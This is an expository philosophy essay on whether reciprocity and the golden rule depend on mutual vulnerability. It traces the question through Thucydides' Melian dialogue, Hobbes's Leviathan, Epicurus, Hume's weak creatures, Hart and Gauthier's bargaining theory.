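# Mutual Vulnerability as a Precondition for Reciprocity and the Golden Rule

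## The golden rule, reciprocity and the power to harm

The golden rule is the principle that you should treat others as you would want to be treated in their place. Reciprocity is the practice of returning benefit for benefit and harm for harm. Some philosophers and historians have linked both to mutual vulnerability. In their view, people deal fairly with one another because each has something to fear from the others, and anyone with nothing to fear would have little reason to be fair. The idea goes back at least to the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote about the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC.

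### The Melian dialogue

In 416 BC, according to Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a small island colony of Sparta that had tried to stay out of the war. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to negotiate with the Melian leaders. The envoys said that they would not claim any right to their empire, and that the Melians should not protest that they had done Athens no wrong, because both sides knew that "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". Between unequals, they said, the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it.

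"Equals in power" is the wording of the translator Richard Crawley. The Greek is closer to "equal compulsion", the phrase used in Sententiae Antiquae's *The Strong and the Weak* (2019), a classicist's comparison of several English versions. Thomas Hobbes, who later built a political theory on people's roughly equal power to kill one another, translated the envoys' words in Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* as "justice is then only agreed on when the necessity is equal". The ability to compel is different from strength, since a small state with a fortress on a trade route may be far weaker than its neighbour and still able to force concessions from it. The envoys denied that the Melians had any such power over Athens. The condition they had in mind is best called rough equality, meaning a balance of power in which no party is so strong that it can safely ignore what the others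 might do to it.

Since they could not talk about justice, the Melians argued from Athenian self-interest. They called fair dealing a "common protection" that anyone in danger may need to appeal to, including Athens, whose fall would set off a terrible revenge. The Athenian envoys granted that their empire might end and said they would take the risk. They feared a rival power such as Sparta less than their own subjects. The Melians then offered to be neutral and friendly. The envoys refused, saying that Melian hostility could do Athens less damage than Melian friendship, which the subject cities would read as a sign of weakness. When the Melians warned that attacking one neutral would make enemies of all the others, the envoys replied that they had little fear of the mainland states and worried more about islanders outside the empire and resentful subjects within it.

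Athens had little to fear from Melos but a good deal to fear from others, as its envoys acknowledged. Both sides argued from this vulnerability. The Melians thought it should make Athens gentler, while the Athenians thought it required them to be harsh, so that nobody would mistake restraint for fear. Though it did not help the Melians, vulnerability to third parties can evidently make a strong state either gentler or harsher.

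The Melians refused to submit. During the siege they twice captured part of the Athenian lines, killing some of the men there the first time. They surrendered after reinforcements arrived from Athens and someone inside the city turned traitor. The Athenians killed all the grown men they took, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent out five hundred colonists of their own.

It is uncertain how closely the dialogue matches what the envoys said. In a passage that Sententiae Antiquae translates, Thucydides admits that he could not reproduce speeches exactly. He gave his speakers the words he thought most fitting for the occasion, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had said. The dialogue is good evidence that a Greek of the time could state the argument in full, but weaker evidence of what Athenian officials believed.

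### Two forms and two readings of the golden rule

The golden rule has a positive and a negative form. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus gives the positive form, telling people to do to others whatever they would have others do to them. The negative form appears in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, who died around 479 BC. When a disciple asks for a single word to guide a whole life, Confucius offers *shu*, which English translators often translate as "reciprocity", and explains that it means never imposing on others what you would not choose for yourself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* calls this the "silver rule" and considers it much easier to keep than the positive form, which requires active fairness and help. People in any society mostly agree on what counts as mistreatment and already expect each other to avoid it.

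Some people who cite the golden rule, in either form, mean an exchange in which I treat you well so that you will treat me well. Others mean role reversal, which is judging an act by imagining yourself on its receiving end, whether or not you could ever be in that position.

Suppose a woman takes in a parcel for the man next door. If he will live there for years, exchange gives her a reason to do so, because when she is out he can take in her parcel or leave it in the rain. Now suppose he has already moved abroad and will never learn who found his parcel on the step. She would have to walk to the post office to send it on, and he can neither help nor harm her. Exchange therefore gives her no reason to send it, but role reversal still does, because in his place she would want somebody to send it.

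Role reversal therefore needs only a person whose situation one can imagine, whereas exchange needs a partner who can respond. Some old versions of the rule apply it to people who could hardly respond. The Roman philosopher Seneca, writing about slaves, advised a master to treat those below him as he would wish those above to treat him. The Hebrew scriptures tell the Israelites to love the stranger who lives among them, because they were once strangers in Egypt. That reason rests on the memory of having been in the same position, and does not depend on the stranger's power to repay or retaliate.

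Reciprocity and the golden rule also differ when somebody behaves badly. Reciprocity means returning the harm, while the golden rule, read literally, means treating others as you would want to be treated, regardless of what they have done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as the one place where the rule goes too far, because it seems to require victims to keep treating an abuser well for ever. The encyclopedia's reply is that the rule doesn't require silence, and that a victim can condemn the act aloud without taking revenge.

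The difference is often hard to see in everyday life. In small face-to-face groups, as the same encyclopedia points out, others notice when someone fails to return a favour and quietly penalise it. It argues that a person in such a group can keep the golden rule just by following the local customs of give and take, without imagining anyone's point of view, and that in the cultures where the rule began, the "others" it covered were mostly one's peers in clan, class or trade. If that is right, much of what looks like golden-rule conduct may be exchange that has become habit. To find out how much, one has to look at cases where the other party cannot respond, rather than at people who can all reward and punish one another.

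### Being hurt, being deceived, being outlived

A party is vulnerable to another if the other's choices can make it worse off. Three of the several ways this can happen bear most directly on reciprocity.

The most obvious kind of vulnerability is that a person can be hurt, including by being killed, injured, imprisoned or ruined. Retaliation depends on this vulnerability, so someone whom nobody can hurt has no retaliation to fear.

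A party can also be deceived into acting on a false belief. A party that can detect every lie has little to fear from cheats, but one whose own lies nobody can detect is in a still better position, because it can collect what others give in return for a promise and then secretly break it.

The third way is being outlived. Exchange depends on future dealings, and a party that will outlast the other can break its word, dispose of what the other leaves behind, or wait. The Melians, whose city had stood for seven hundred years, put some hope in this. They reminded the Athenian envoys that Athens might one day lose its power and that others would then be there to take revenge. At the end, the envoys told the Melians that they were treating the future as more certain than what lay before their eyes.

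A person can be vulnerable in one of these ways but not another. A grown man may not fear physical harm from his frail mother, but she can still mislead him about what is in her will, and he will very probably outlive her.

Being harmed also differs from being denied help. A farmer who poisons his neighbour's well harms him, while one who merely refuses to share his own well leaves the neighbour as thirsty as he would have been with no farmer next door. Whether a refusal counts as harm, however, depends on the chosen baseline. If the neighbour has drawn water from the farmer's well for twenty years and let his own silt up, a locked gate leaves him worse off than he was yesterday. The distinction roughly matches the two forms of the golden rule, since the negative form forbids harming others and the positive form calls for helping them.

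A weaker party's leverage includes the help it can withhold as well as the harm it can inflict. A stronger party with little to fear from a weaker one may still want something from it. The Athenian envoys told the Melians that Athens would gain by not destroying them, since a surviving city could pay tribute. That gave Melos some leverage, but not much, because Athens could also profit from the island without the Melians, and in the end it did. Withholding help restrains a stronger party only to the extent that the stronger party can neither take what it wants by force nor do without it.

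### Three claims about vulnerability and justice

The claim that justice depends on mutual vulnerability can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The origin claim is that norms of reciprocity arose among rough equals who could harm one another. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche held this view and took it from the Melian dialogue. In a passage from *Human, All Too Human*, quoted in Jelkić's *Nietzsche on Justice and Democracy*, he credits Thucydides with seeing that justice begins between parties of about equal power. When neither is clearly stronger and a fight would injure both without settling anything, they start to negotiate, and each ends up with what it values more than the other does. Nietzsche concludes that exchange is "the original characteristic of justice". In the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he repeats the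 point and makes a balance of power the precondition of all contracts and therefore of all law. The historical support for this account is thin, because the dialogue describes an unequal pair who failed to reach fair terms, and one such failure reveals little about how people first reached them. Nietzsche's account is plausible, but showing that it is true would take a very different kind of evidence, from early societies or from other animals.

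The motive claim is that a self-interested agent has reason to follow norms such as reciprocity and the golden rule only if others can harm it for breaking them. Athenian speakers elsewhere in Thucydides come close to this claim when they say that people with "the power to compel" have no need to go to law. The claim covers only what self-interested agents have reason to do, so it leaves open how many people are purely self-interested and allows for a great deal of kindness from those who are not.

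The duty claim is that obligations of justice hold only between parties who are vulnerable to one another. If it is true, and if Athens had nothing to fear from Melos, then the killing of the Melian men may have been cruel but was not unjust. The envoys' words are more cautious than this claim, though readers often take them to be asserting it. Crawley's "as the world goes" translates a Greek phrase about human reasoning or argument, which suggests that the envoys were describing when people bother to argue about justice, not when justice exists. In an earlier speech in Thucydides, Athenians even ask for praise, saying that rulers deserve it if they are "more observant of justice than they might have been, considering their power". This makes sense only if the strong can treat the weak more justly or less justly. It does not refute the duty claim, because people can also be praised for giving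 what they did not owe.

Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false. Suppose mountain huts have a custom that whoever burns the firewood chops more before leaving. A traveller is crossing the pass once, unseen, and leaving the country for good, so the next person to reach the hut will never be able to harm him.

Suppose the custom began among shepherds who could each have burned the others' stores. The origin claim is then true of it. Suppose also that the traveller would feel wretched for a week if he left the stove cold. The motive claim is then false, because his conscience gives him a selfish reason to chop wood without anyone else enforcing the custom. If he also owes the next person the wood, the duty claim is false too. Someone might object that conscience is only the residue of old punishments, but even if his reason came from them, he has it now.

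Only the motive claim would hold in a version of the story where a preacher taught the custom as kindness to strangers, and travellers like this one had no conscience but still owed the wood. Only the duty claim would hold if the preacher had taught the custom and the traveller had a conscience, but nobody could owe anything to a person who would never be able to affect him. Chopping the wood would then be generous, but leaving the stove cold would wrong no one.

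People do slide from one claim to another, most often from a claim about motive to one about duty. That step needs the further premise that people are obliged to do only what is in their own interest. If the premise is true, a party that no one can punish for a breach has no obligations of justice to anyone. But someone who rejects it can accept all that the envoys said about Athenian interests and still hold that Athens wronged the Melians.

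## Hobbes: from equal vulnerability to the golden rule

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade in which England had fought a civil war and executed its king. He argued for a claim close to one that the Athenian envoys at Melos had merely asserted, that justice depends on equal power. He starts from people's ability to kill one another and reaches the golden rule two chapters later. In his argument, equality leads first to war, and people acquire a reason to be fair only because the war is so terrible.

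### From equality to war

Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, opens with the claim that nature has made people roughly equal in body and mind. Hobbes admits that one man may be plainly stronger or quicker than another. But he thinks the difference is never large enough for the stronger man to claim a benefit that the weaker cannot also claim. The weakest person "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

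A plot can succeed against even a strong man because he sleeps, eats what others have cooked, and can be wrong about who means him harm, while an alliance can defeat him because he cannot fight a crowd alone. To escape Hobbes's equality, a party would have to be safe from both.

Hobbes argues half-jokingly that people are equal in mind. He says that practical wisdom comes from experience, which people gain equally over time. He adds that almost everyone thinks himself wiser than most other people, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than everyone being content with his share.

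Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. Suppose a man has planted a field. A neighbour who knew he was much weaker would probably leave it alone, but a neighbour of about the same ability has a fair chance of taking it, and a better one if he brings friends. The planter knows this, and so does the neighbour, who will face the same danger from the next invader once the field is his. Hobbes calls their state of mind "diffidence", meaning distrust. The reasonable response is to strike first and master as many people as possible, until nobody left could be a threat. Even modest people have to do this, because some men enjoy conquest for its own sake and would sooner or later overrun anyone who only defended himself. People also fight over reputation, sometimes because of a word or a smile.

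Hobbes calls the result a war of every man against every man. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People may fight only now and then, but each knows that the others are ready to. Nobody farms, builds or sails, because someone else may take the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short".

In *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, the political theorist Kinch Hoekstra (2007) stresses that Hobbes's people are wretched because they are free and equal. Readers often compare their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If the same two people met repeatedly, each could reward restraint and punish attack, and cooperation might develop without a government. Hoekstra doubts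 that this would happen among Hobbes's people, because such cooperation has to start with low-risk exchanges, whereas their first meeting may be fatal and killing the other party removes a future threat. The power to kill is therefore a rather poor basis for reciprocity, since a dead victim cannot retaliate, though his friends might.

Hobbes did not offer this as a history of mankind. He says that the war never extended over the whole world. His examples are parts of America as Europeans then imagined them, countries that have collapsed into civil war, and kings, who face one another like gladiators with forts, guns and spies along their borders. Two of the three come after the founding of states. The argument therefore gives the origin claim little support. It does support the motive claim, because it concerns what people have reason to do whenever nothing protects them from one another.

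### From war to the golden rule

The way out depends partly on passion and partly on reason. People fear death, want a comfortable life and hope to get one by working. They then use reason to work out terms of peace, which Hobbes calls the laws of nature.

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that in war everyone has a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. By a right he means a liberty, the absence of any obligation to act otherwise. While everyone keeps this liberty, nobody, however strong or clever, can count on living out a natural lifespan. The first law of nature is therefore to seek peace where there is some hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is that each person should give up his right to all things if others will do the same, and be content with as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Hobbes identifies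 this law with the Gospel's golden rule.

Chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, adds seventeen more laws. The most important requires people to keep their covenants, which are agreements that one or both sides must carry out later. Others call for gratitude, for pardoning those who repent, and for punishing only with an eye to future good. Hobbes's fifth law condemns a man who holds on to things he doesn't need when others need them. Hobbes bases this law on preventing war rather than on charity. He argues that people will fight for what they need to stay alive, so anyone who opposes them for the sake of luxuries is to blame for the war that follows.

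Since most people are too busy or too careless to follow the whole derivation, Hobbes offers them an "easie sum", which is the golden rule in its negative form. To apply it, he imagines weighing other people's actions against your own on a pair of scales. If theirs seem too heavy, he says to swap the two, so that your passions and self-love add nothing to the weight.

Swapping the pans of the scale is role reversal. In Hobbes's theory, it corrects a bias but doesn't supply a motive. Someone who already wants peace, because he fears the alternative, can use it to work out which terms are fair. A man without that fear could carry out the exercise perfectly, learn exactly how his conduct looks to those below him, and still find no reason in Hobbes's argument to change it.

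### When the laws bind

Hobbes held that these laws always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, where they require a sincere desire and effort to have people live by them. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward conduct, only when it is safe to obey. A man who was modest and kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himselfe a prey to others" and ruin himself, which would defeat the purpose of the laws.

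The inner obligation has some force even in war. As Hoekstra reads Hobbes, a person in the natural condition may do anything to others, including torture them, but only if he believes it will help him survive. Hurting them without this purpose is cruelty and breaks the law of nature, although Hobbes would not call it unjust.

Hobbes excuses people from outwardly obeying the laws of nature when obedience would make them prey to others. A man who has enough assurance that others will keep the laws towards him, and who still breaks them, has no such excuse. According to Hobbes, he is seeking war, and with it his own destruction. A stronger party also seems to lack the excuse, since it can keep the laws without becoming anyone's prey. But if nobody can destroy it, breaking the laws doesn't lead to its destruction, and it loses Hobbes's reason for keeping them.

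Among ordinary people, the remedy is a government. Hobbes says in chapter 15 that there must be a power able to punish a breach of covenant by more than the offender would gain from it before anyone can speak of just and unjust. Once that power exists, the parties to a bargain no longer need to be able to harm each other. A widow with nobody to fight for her can hold a rich merchant to his contract because he fears the courts. Mutual vulnerability gives people a reason to set up such a power, but they keep their agreements afterwards because they are all vulnerable to it.

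### The reply to the Fool

The hardest question about Hobbes's theory comes from a character he calls the Fool, after the fool in the Psalms who says in his heart that there is no God. The Fool accepts that covenants exist and that breaking them counts as injustice, but he asks whether injustice may sometimes be reasonable, particularly when it brings a man so much that he can ignore everyone else's power.

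Hobbes first sets aside promises between people who have no security that either will perform, because he does not regard these as binding covenants. He considers only cases where a power exists to enforce the promise or where the other side has already done its part. If a baron has promised some masons silver for a castle wall, and they have built it, does he have a reason to pay?

Hobbes replies that an act which foreseeably tends towards a man's destruction is unreasonable even if it happens to turn out well, and that breaking a covenant is such an act. In a state of war nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his covenant, and thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can expect no safety beyond "his own single Power". No group would take him in or keep him except by mistake, and he cannot sensibly rely on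 other people's mistakes when he will die if they throw him out.

For most people this is a good argument. The baron needs guards for his wall, and men who have watched him cheat the masons will wonder when he will cheat them. The argument depends on others learning of the breach, or at least on the baron being unable to count on secrecy. It is also weaker against a man who is loyal to his friends and cheats only outsiders. Smugglers may trust one another while swindling farmers, so Hobbes must also claim that people who see someone cheat a stranger will expect him to cheat his allies too.

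Now suppose the baron can survive alone. He has a spring and an endless store of grain inside a wall that nobody can get over, and he never needs to leave. The masons tell everyone what he did, and no one will ever join him, but he has no use for company. Hobbes's reply gives this baron no reason to pay. The point about luck no longer applies, because the breach does not tend towards his destruction, and the point about allies assumes a need he does not have. Hobbes also warns that a man who gains a throne by rebellion teaches others to take it from him the same way, but that should worry only someone whom others could overthrow.

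Hobbes could answer that no such baron exists, because real lords get old, fall ill and need other people to carry their grain. This is a fair defence of a theory about human beings, but it does not show that keeping covenants is reasonable for an agent that lacks these weaknesses and does not depend on others.

### Irresistible power

Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers such an agent. In chapter 31 (*Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*), he asks what gives God the right to rule over people and make them suffer. He derives this right from God's "irresistible power", rather than from the gratitude people owe God for creating them, as many Christians would have done.

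Hobbes bases the argument on his account of war. By nature everyone had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. No one could enforce this right, so people gave it up for their own safety and agreed to set up a sovereign. But a man whose power nobody could resist would have had no reason to give it up. He could have ruled the others, and defended both himself and them, at his own discretion and without any pact.

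Hobbes uses the Book of Job to argue that the right to afflict people comes from power and does not require any fault on their part. In the story, God lets Job, a good man, lose his children, his wealth and his health, and Job's friends assume that he must have sinned. God asks Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth, which Hobbes reads as an appeal to power.

Hobbes sets the threshold very high in his earlier book *De Cive*. The exceptional man would have to be so strong that all the others together could not resist him. Mutual fear is the only reason Hobbes gives there for why people gave up their right to rule, and a man that strong would have nothing to fear.

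In the same chapter, Hobbes argues that if God's right comes from his power, people's duty to obey him comes from their weakness. The duty cannot come from a contract, since nobody made one. Hobbes distinguishes two kinds of natural obligation. In the first, physical obstacles bind all created things, including the heavens, which keep to their courses. In the second, hope and fear bind people, because someone who has no hope of resisting a stronger party has to yield to it. Since there is "no kicking against the pricks", people's obligation to obey God is of the second kind.

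Here the weaker party must obey, and the stronger party owes nothing in return. Hobbes defines injustice as breach of covenant, so the stronger party cannot act unjustly, because it has never made a covenant. He imagines his irresistible man defending the others as well as himself, but gives no reason why he should.

This may commit Hobbes only to the motive claim, not to the duty claim. *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* distinguishes why I ought to behave as a good citizen from what could induce me to do so if knowing my obligation were not enough. If Hobbes kept these apart, someone with nothing to fear would lose the inducement but still have the obligation. Hobbes gives this reading some support at the end of chapter 15, where he says that the laws of nature are really only theorems about self-preservation, but are properly laws if we think of them as God's commands. A tyrant whom no army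 could harm would then still have an obligation, because he would still be weaker than God.

That explains why the tyrant still has duties, since there is someone he has to fear. It does not apply to a party with no superior, and in chapter 31 such a party has the right to rule because it has no reason to give that right up. There, at least, Hobbes moves directly from motive to duty. On balance, he seems to hold the duty claim, with the qualification that a party may be vulnerable to someone other than the person it is dealing with.

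### Equality that people have to acknowledge

Hobbes also argues that people should acknowledge one another as equals whether or not nature has made them so, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This is his ninth law of nature, which he directs against Aristotle's view that some people are by nature fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes replies that very few people are foolish enough to prefer being governed by others to governing themselves. He calls the breach of this law pride. The tenth law follows from it and forbids anyone making peace to keep a right for himself that he would not want everyone else to keep.

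Izukura points out in *Hobbes on Human Equality* that natural equality is a cause of war, while equality of rights is a condition of peace.

Hoekstra's chapter "Hobbesian Equality", in *Hobbes Today* (2013, edited by Lloyd), puts the ninth law at the centre of Hobbes's position. Hoekstra first shows how often Hobbes admits that people are unequal. Hobbes lists the natural powers as strength, experience, reason and passion, and somewhere in his works he says that people differ widely in each. He also exempts children from his claim about killing, since any healthy adult could overpower a newborn.

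Being able to kill each other does not make two people equal either. Hoekstra imagines a fight in which Alpha has a 60% chance of killing Gamma, and Gamma has a 40% chance of killing Alpha. If they have some idea of the odds, Alpha will tend to advance and take things, and Gamma will tend to retreat. James Tyrrell, a critic writing in 1692, made the point with a story about a pope who choked on a fly in his drink. If the power to kill were enough for equality, a fly that had choked him on purpose would have been his equal. Tyrrell also observed that strong men can form alliances too, and may be just as cunning as weak ones.

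A defender of Hobbes could say that death is so bad that any serious risk of it is intolerable, whatever the exact odds. Even a man with only a one in ten chance of dying in each fight has slightly less than an even chance of surviving seven fights. Hoekstra, in his chapter in Lloyd, grants that this argument has force but denies that people weigh death so heavily, or that Hobbes thought they did. People cross a busy road for sweeter fruit, and Hobbes himself says that most men would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged.

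The ninth law depends on that last observation. In Hoekstra's reading, Hobbes's case rests less on people's equal power to destroy one another than on their refusal to live quietly with others who treat them as inferiors. They must acknowledge one another as equals, or they will be inclined to destroy one another. This reading fits the law's wording better than the usual one and explains why Hobbes could keep asserting an equality he had so often denied.

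It also means that the weaker party needs less power to be protected by the ninth law than to be a rough equal in the sense of chapter 13, which requires the ability to kill. It need only be willing to fight when treated as an inferior, and able to inflict losses greater than what the stronger party would gain by winning. A small people in difficult mountains may be able to do this to an empire it has no chance of defeating.

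Acknowledged equality can therefore substitute for actual equality over a fairly wide range, but the weaker side must keep some power to inflict losses. The Melians held out for equal terms, as Hobbes would have predicted, but Athens was willing to accept the losses of a siege, and nothing in the ninth law shows that it miscalculated.

The law also depends on what the weaker party thinks of itself, because it covers people who "think themselves equall". A stronger party could therefore satisfy it either by offering equal terms or by persuading the others that they deserve less. Hobbes thought that hardly anyone would accept deserving less. But in *De Cive* he describes people who submit to God because they despair of resisting him, and he regards their submission as reasonable. If despair makes it reasonable to obey God, it seems that it would also make it reasonable to obey an irresistible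 human ruler, and people who submitted to such a ruler would no longer insist on equal terms.

The argument from peace gives a party no reason to acknowledge others as equals if it is strong enough to lose nothing by refusing. Hobbes never suggests that God should acknowledge human beings as his equals, and the man of irresistible power he imagines would have no more reason to do so. About a century after *Leviathan*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what such a party would owe to creatures too weak to make it feel their resentment.

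## Hume, Gauthier and those too weak to bargain

Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that a party with nothing to fear from weaker creatures would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. This is the best-known statement of that claim about duty. Other philosophers made similar claims long before and after him, though they drew the line around justice in different places.

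### Epicurus: a pact not to harm

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens from about 306 BC, describes natural justice in *Principal Doctrines, 31* as a useful pact among people not to harm one another or be harmed. In a later saying, which appears in Macmillan's *The Principal Doctrines of Epicureanism*, he adds that justice is nothing in itself and exists only as such a pact, wherever and whenever people deal with each other.

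Justice therefore does not cover everyone. According to *Principal Doctrines, 32*, nothing is just or unjust towards animals that cannot make such agreements, or towards peoples who "either could not or would not form mutual covenants".

For Epicurus, justice depends on whether a party can and will make an agreement, not on how strong it is. A wolf can kill a shepherd, but the shepherd cannot settle terms with it, so nothing he does to the wolf is unjust. A people that could keep a treaty but refuses to make one also loses the protection of justice. The sayings are less clear about a weak people that would sign a treaty with a strong neighbour who sees no use in one. If there is no justice without a pact, the strong neighbour can avoid any obligations of justice by declining. Epicurus does not draw this conclusion, but it follows if people make pacts only with those who might otherwise hurt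 them.

### Hume's weak creatures

Hume tries to find out what justice is for by imagining changes in the human condition. By justice he mainly means respecting property and keeping promises. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother to divide it up. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about himself, nobody would need a promise to be sure of help. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat, and a good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he finds. In each case the rules are no longer useful, so Hume concludes that they no longer bind anyone.

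He then imagines a species living among human beings, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". The "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would be under no restraint of justice towards them. The creatures could have no property, because they would have to immediately give up whatever their masters wanted. Only kindness would restrain the masters. Hume says such dealings could not be called society, which requires some degree of equality.

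Hume's creatures would probably pass Epicurus's test, since a being that understands orders could also understand a treaty. But they have no means of making a stronger party keep one.

Rules of property are useless to everybody when goods are as plentiful as air, but in the case of the weak creatures they are useless only to the masters. The creatures would find them very useful, because they could then keep their food. Hume says that "no inconvenience ever results" from a power as secure as the masters' power, which is true only if the creatures' inconvenience does not count. He traces justice to its usefulness to the public, so he needs a reason for leaving the creatures out of the public, and the only reason he offers is that they are weak.

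A defender could reply that Hume is explaining how people come to have rules of justice, and that creatures who can't cause trouble would have no influence on that process. This is a reasonable defence of the origin claim, but it does not establish the duty claim, because people who made a rule for their own benefit may still owe its protection to others.

Hume next imagines human beings who, far from being weak, can each survive and reproduce alone, and who have no dealings with one another. Such a being, he says, would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, and would put itself before every other being whenever it could. Restraint would serve no purpose because none of them needs anything from the others. Hume then considers families, which need some rules to live together, groups of families, which need rules that cover the whole group, and societies that trade with each other,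 which find it useful to extend the rules further still. In his view, justice has come to cover more people as they have had more to do with one another.

Hume also considers real groups. He says animals are plainly in the position of the weak creatures. He writes that the superiority of Europeans over the native peoples of America "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and that the Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many countries, he adds, men have reduced women to something like slavery and denied them property. Men acting together are physically strong enough to maintain this, but Hume thinks women's charm and persuasion usually allow them to break up the alliance and share in men's rights.

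Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, finds it hard to know how Hume would show that the Europeans were unjust as well as cruel. Perhaps Hume thought they had overestimated their superiority, and his word "tempted" suggests a convenient mistake. But Hume gives no sign of noticing that, if this is the whole explanation, the injustice of a conquest depends on how well its victims can resist, so an invader with powerful enough weapons would be inhumane but not unjust.

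Hume's remarks about women raise a similar difficulty. They show that he didn't think of power as purely physical, since people who would lose every fight can still have leverage over those who want their affection. But if women in some country had no such influence, his argument would imply that the men there did them no injustice by denying them property.

### Did Hume require equal power?

Since John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), most philosophers have read Hume as listing three conditions for justice. Goods must be moderately scarce, people must be only moderately generous, and they must be roughly equal in power. Several interpreters reject the third condition or read it differently.

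Baier (1980) points out in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* contains only the conditions about scarcity and selfishness. She thinks he added the condition about equality because he had been reflecting on relations between men and women. In the *Treatise* he had explained why societies demand chastity of women more than of men, which naturally raised the question of whether women had been parties to that rule or men had imposed it on them. Sugden takes the *Treatise* as Hume's theory of justice because he considers it the deeper work, although Hume asked readers to treat the later books as definitive.

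Baier also questions whether people have to help make a rule to benefit from it. Children don't make laws, but they can have rights under laws that adults agree on. She suggests that the most charitable reading of Hume's passage is that powerless creatures cannot rely on the conventions of the powerful to protect them. The passage would then be a warning about what tends to happen to the weak, which is much easier to accept than a denial that anyone can wrong them.

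Cruise (2020) argues in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* that Hume requires interdependence. Hume tests his other conditions by imagining too much and too little of something, such as extreme plenty and extreme want. According to Cruise, the weak creatures and the solitary beings are another such pair, since the former are totally dependent and the latter totally independent. He adds that Hume cannot mean physical strength, because Hume puts animals in the position of the weak creatures although many animals are much stronger than people.

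Cruise's point about animals is good, but Cruise also says that only the weak creatures could gain from dealing with us, which is hard to reconcile with Hume's description. The creatures have possessions that their masters want, and they obey their masters' commands, so the masters presumably live partly off their work. A slave owner may likewise depend heavily on his slaves' work. The creatures' problem, like the Melians', is that they can't refuse. Being able to refuse is a weaker condition than Hobbes's, which requires the power to kill, but Hume's creatures still don't meet it.

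Cruise mentions that Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, objected to Hume that to resent something is to feel that someone has treated you unjustly. If so, Hume cannot use resentment to explain where justice comes from without assuming that creatures already have an idea of it. Vaccari (2023), in *Hume on Justice as a Virtue*, gives resentment a later role in Hume's account. Self-interest first leads people to adopt rules of justice, and resentment then helps to explain how they come to condemn breaches as morally wrong. This seems to avoid the circularity for people who already have rules, but it doesn't explain what the weak creatures resent if nobody can treat them unjustly.

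### Hart and beings with shells

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up these conditions in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He asked which rules any society must have if its members want to survive, and called these rules the minimum content of natural law. He derived them from plain facts about human beings, including that people are easy to injure, approximately equal in strength, only somewhat altruistic, and without everything they need.

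The most important rules are those that restrict violence. Hart argued that they respond to the fact that people are sometimes inclined to attack one another and are usually vulnerable when attacked. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. If human beings became like that, one obvious reason for forbidding murder would disappear. Hart also repeated Hobbes's point about equality, that even the strongest man has to sleep. No one can dominate the others for long without help, so nearly everyone has something to gain from a system of mutual restraint.

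In Hart's example, everyone has an impenetrable shell, so a law against stabbing would be pointless and its absence would harm nobody. If only the village blacksmith had a shell, his neighbours would be as easy to stab as before and would need the law as much as ever. The only change would be that the blacksmith no longer got any protection in return for his restraint. Hart's example shows how a rule can lose its point, but it gives no reason to think that the neighbours lose their claim not to be stabbed because the blacksmith has become safe.

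A shell would protect the blacksmith only from violence. He could still starve if the farmers refused to sell him grain, so he would have a selfish reason to pay his debts and keep his promises to them.

Hart thought a society could survive without protecting everyone, and he acknowledged that slave-owning societies had lasted a long time while denying many of their people basic protection. The system only has to benefit enough people for them to hold down the rest. He called this a painful fact of history and did not suggest that it justified the slave owners. His argument is about why societies have the rules they have and why people usually have reason to obey them, so it supports the motive claim more than the duty claim.

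### Gauthier and the cooperative surplus

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier worked out the argument in more detail in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Moore summarises it, he aimed to derive principles of justice from the choices of a rational, self-interested agent who does not care about the interests of the people he deals with. If this worked, it would explain why people should be moral, since the rules would be in their own interest.

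In Gauthier's mutual-advantage theory, the rules of justice are those that each party gains by accepting, compared with what it could get without agreement. What each party would get without agreement is called the disagreement point. Suppose a fisherman can catch four fish a day from the bank, and a boatbuilder who is bad at fishing can catch two. With her boat and his skill they can catch twelve, which is six more than they would catch separately. Those six fish are the cooperative surplus. Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would try to minimize the largest relative concession that anyone has to make. In this simple case they would split the surplus equally, so he would get seven fish and she would get five.

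A third man can catch nothing and cannot help with the boat, but he needs two fish a day to live. His disagreement point is zero, and the catch is still twelve if he joins. Whatever he eats comes out of the others' shares, so neither of them gains by making an agreement with him.

If the fisherman is strong enough to rob the boatbuilder, he might insist on a disagreement point that counts her two fish as his. Gauthier rules this out with a version of a principle from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, which forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. He supports it with a story about masters who free their slaves in exchange for a promise to go on serving them. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep the promise. Gauthier argues that an agreement that reflects coercion will not last once the coercion ends. People who want others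 to cooperate willingly therefore have to start bargaining from what each could get without force.

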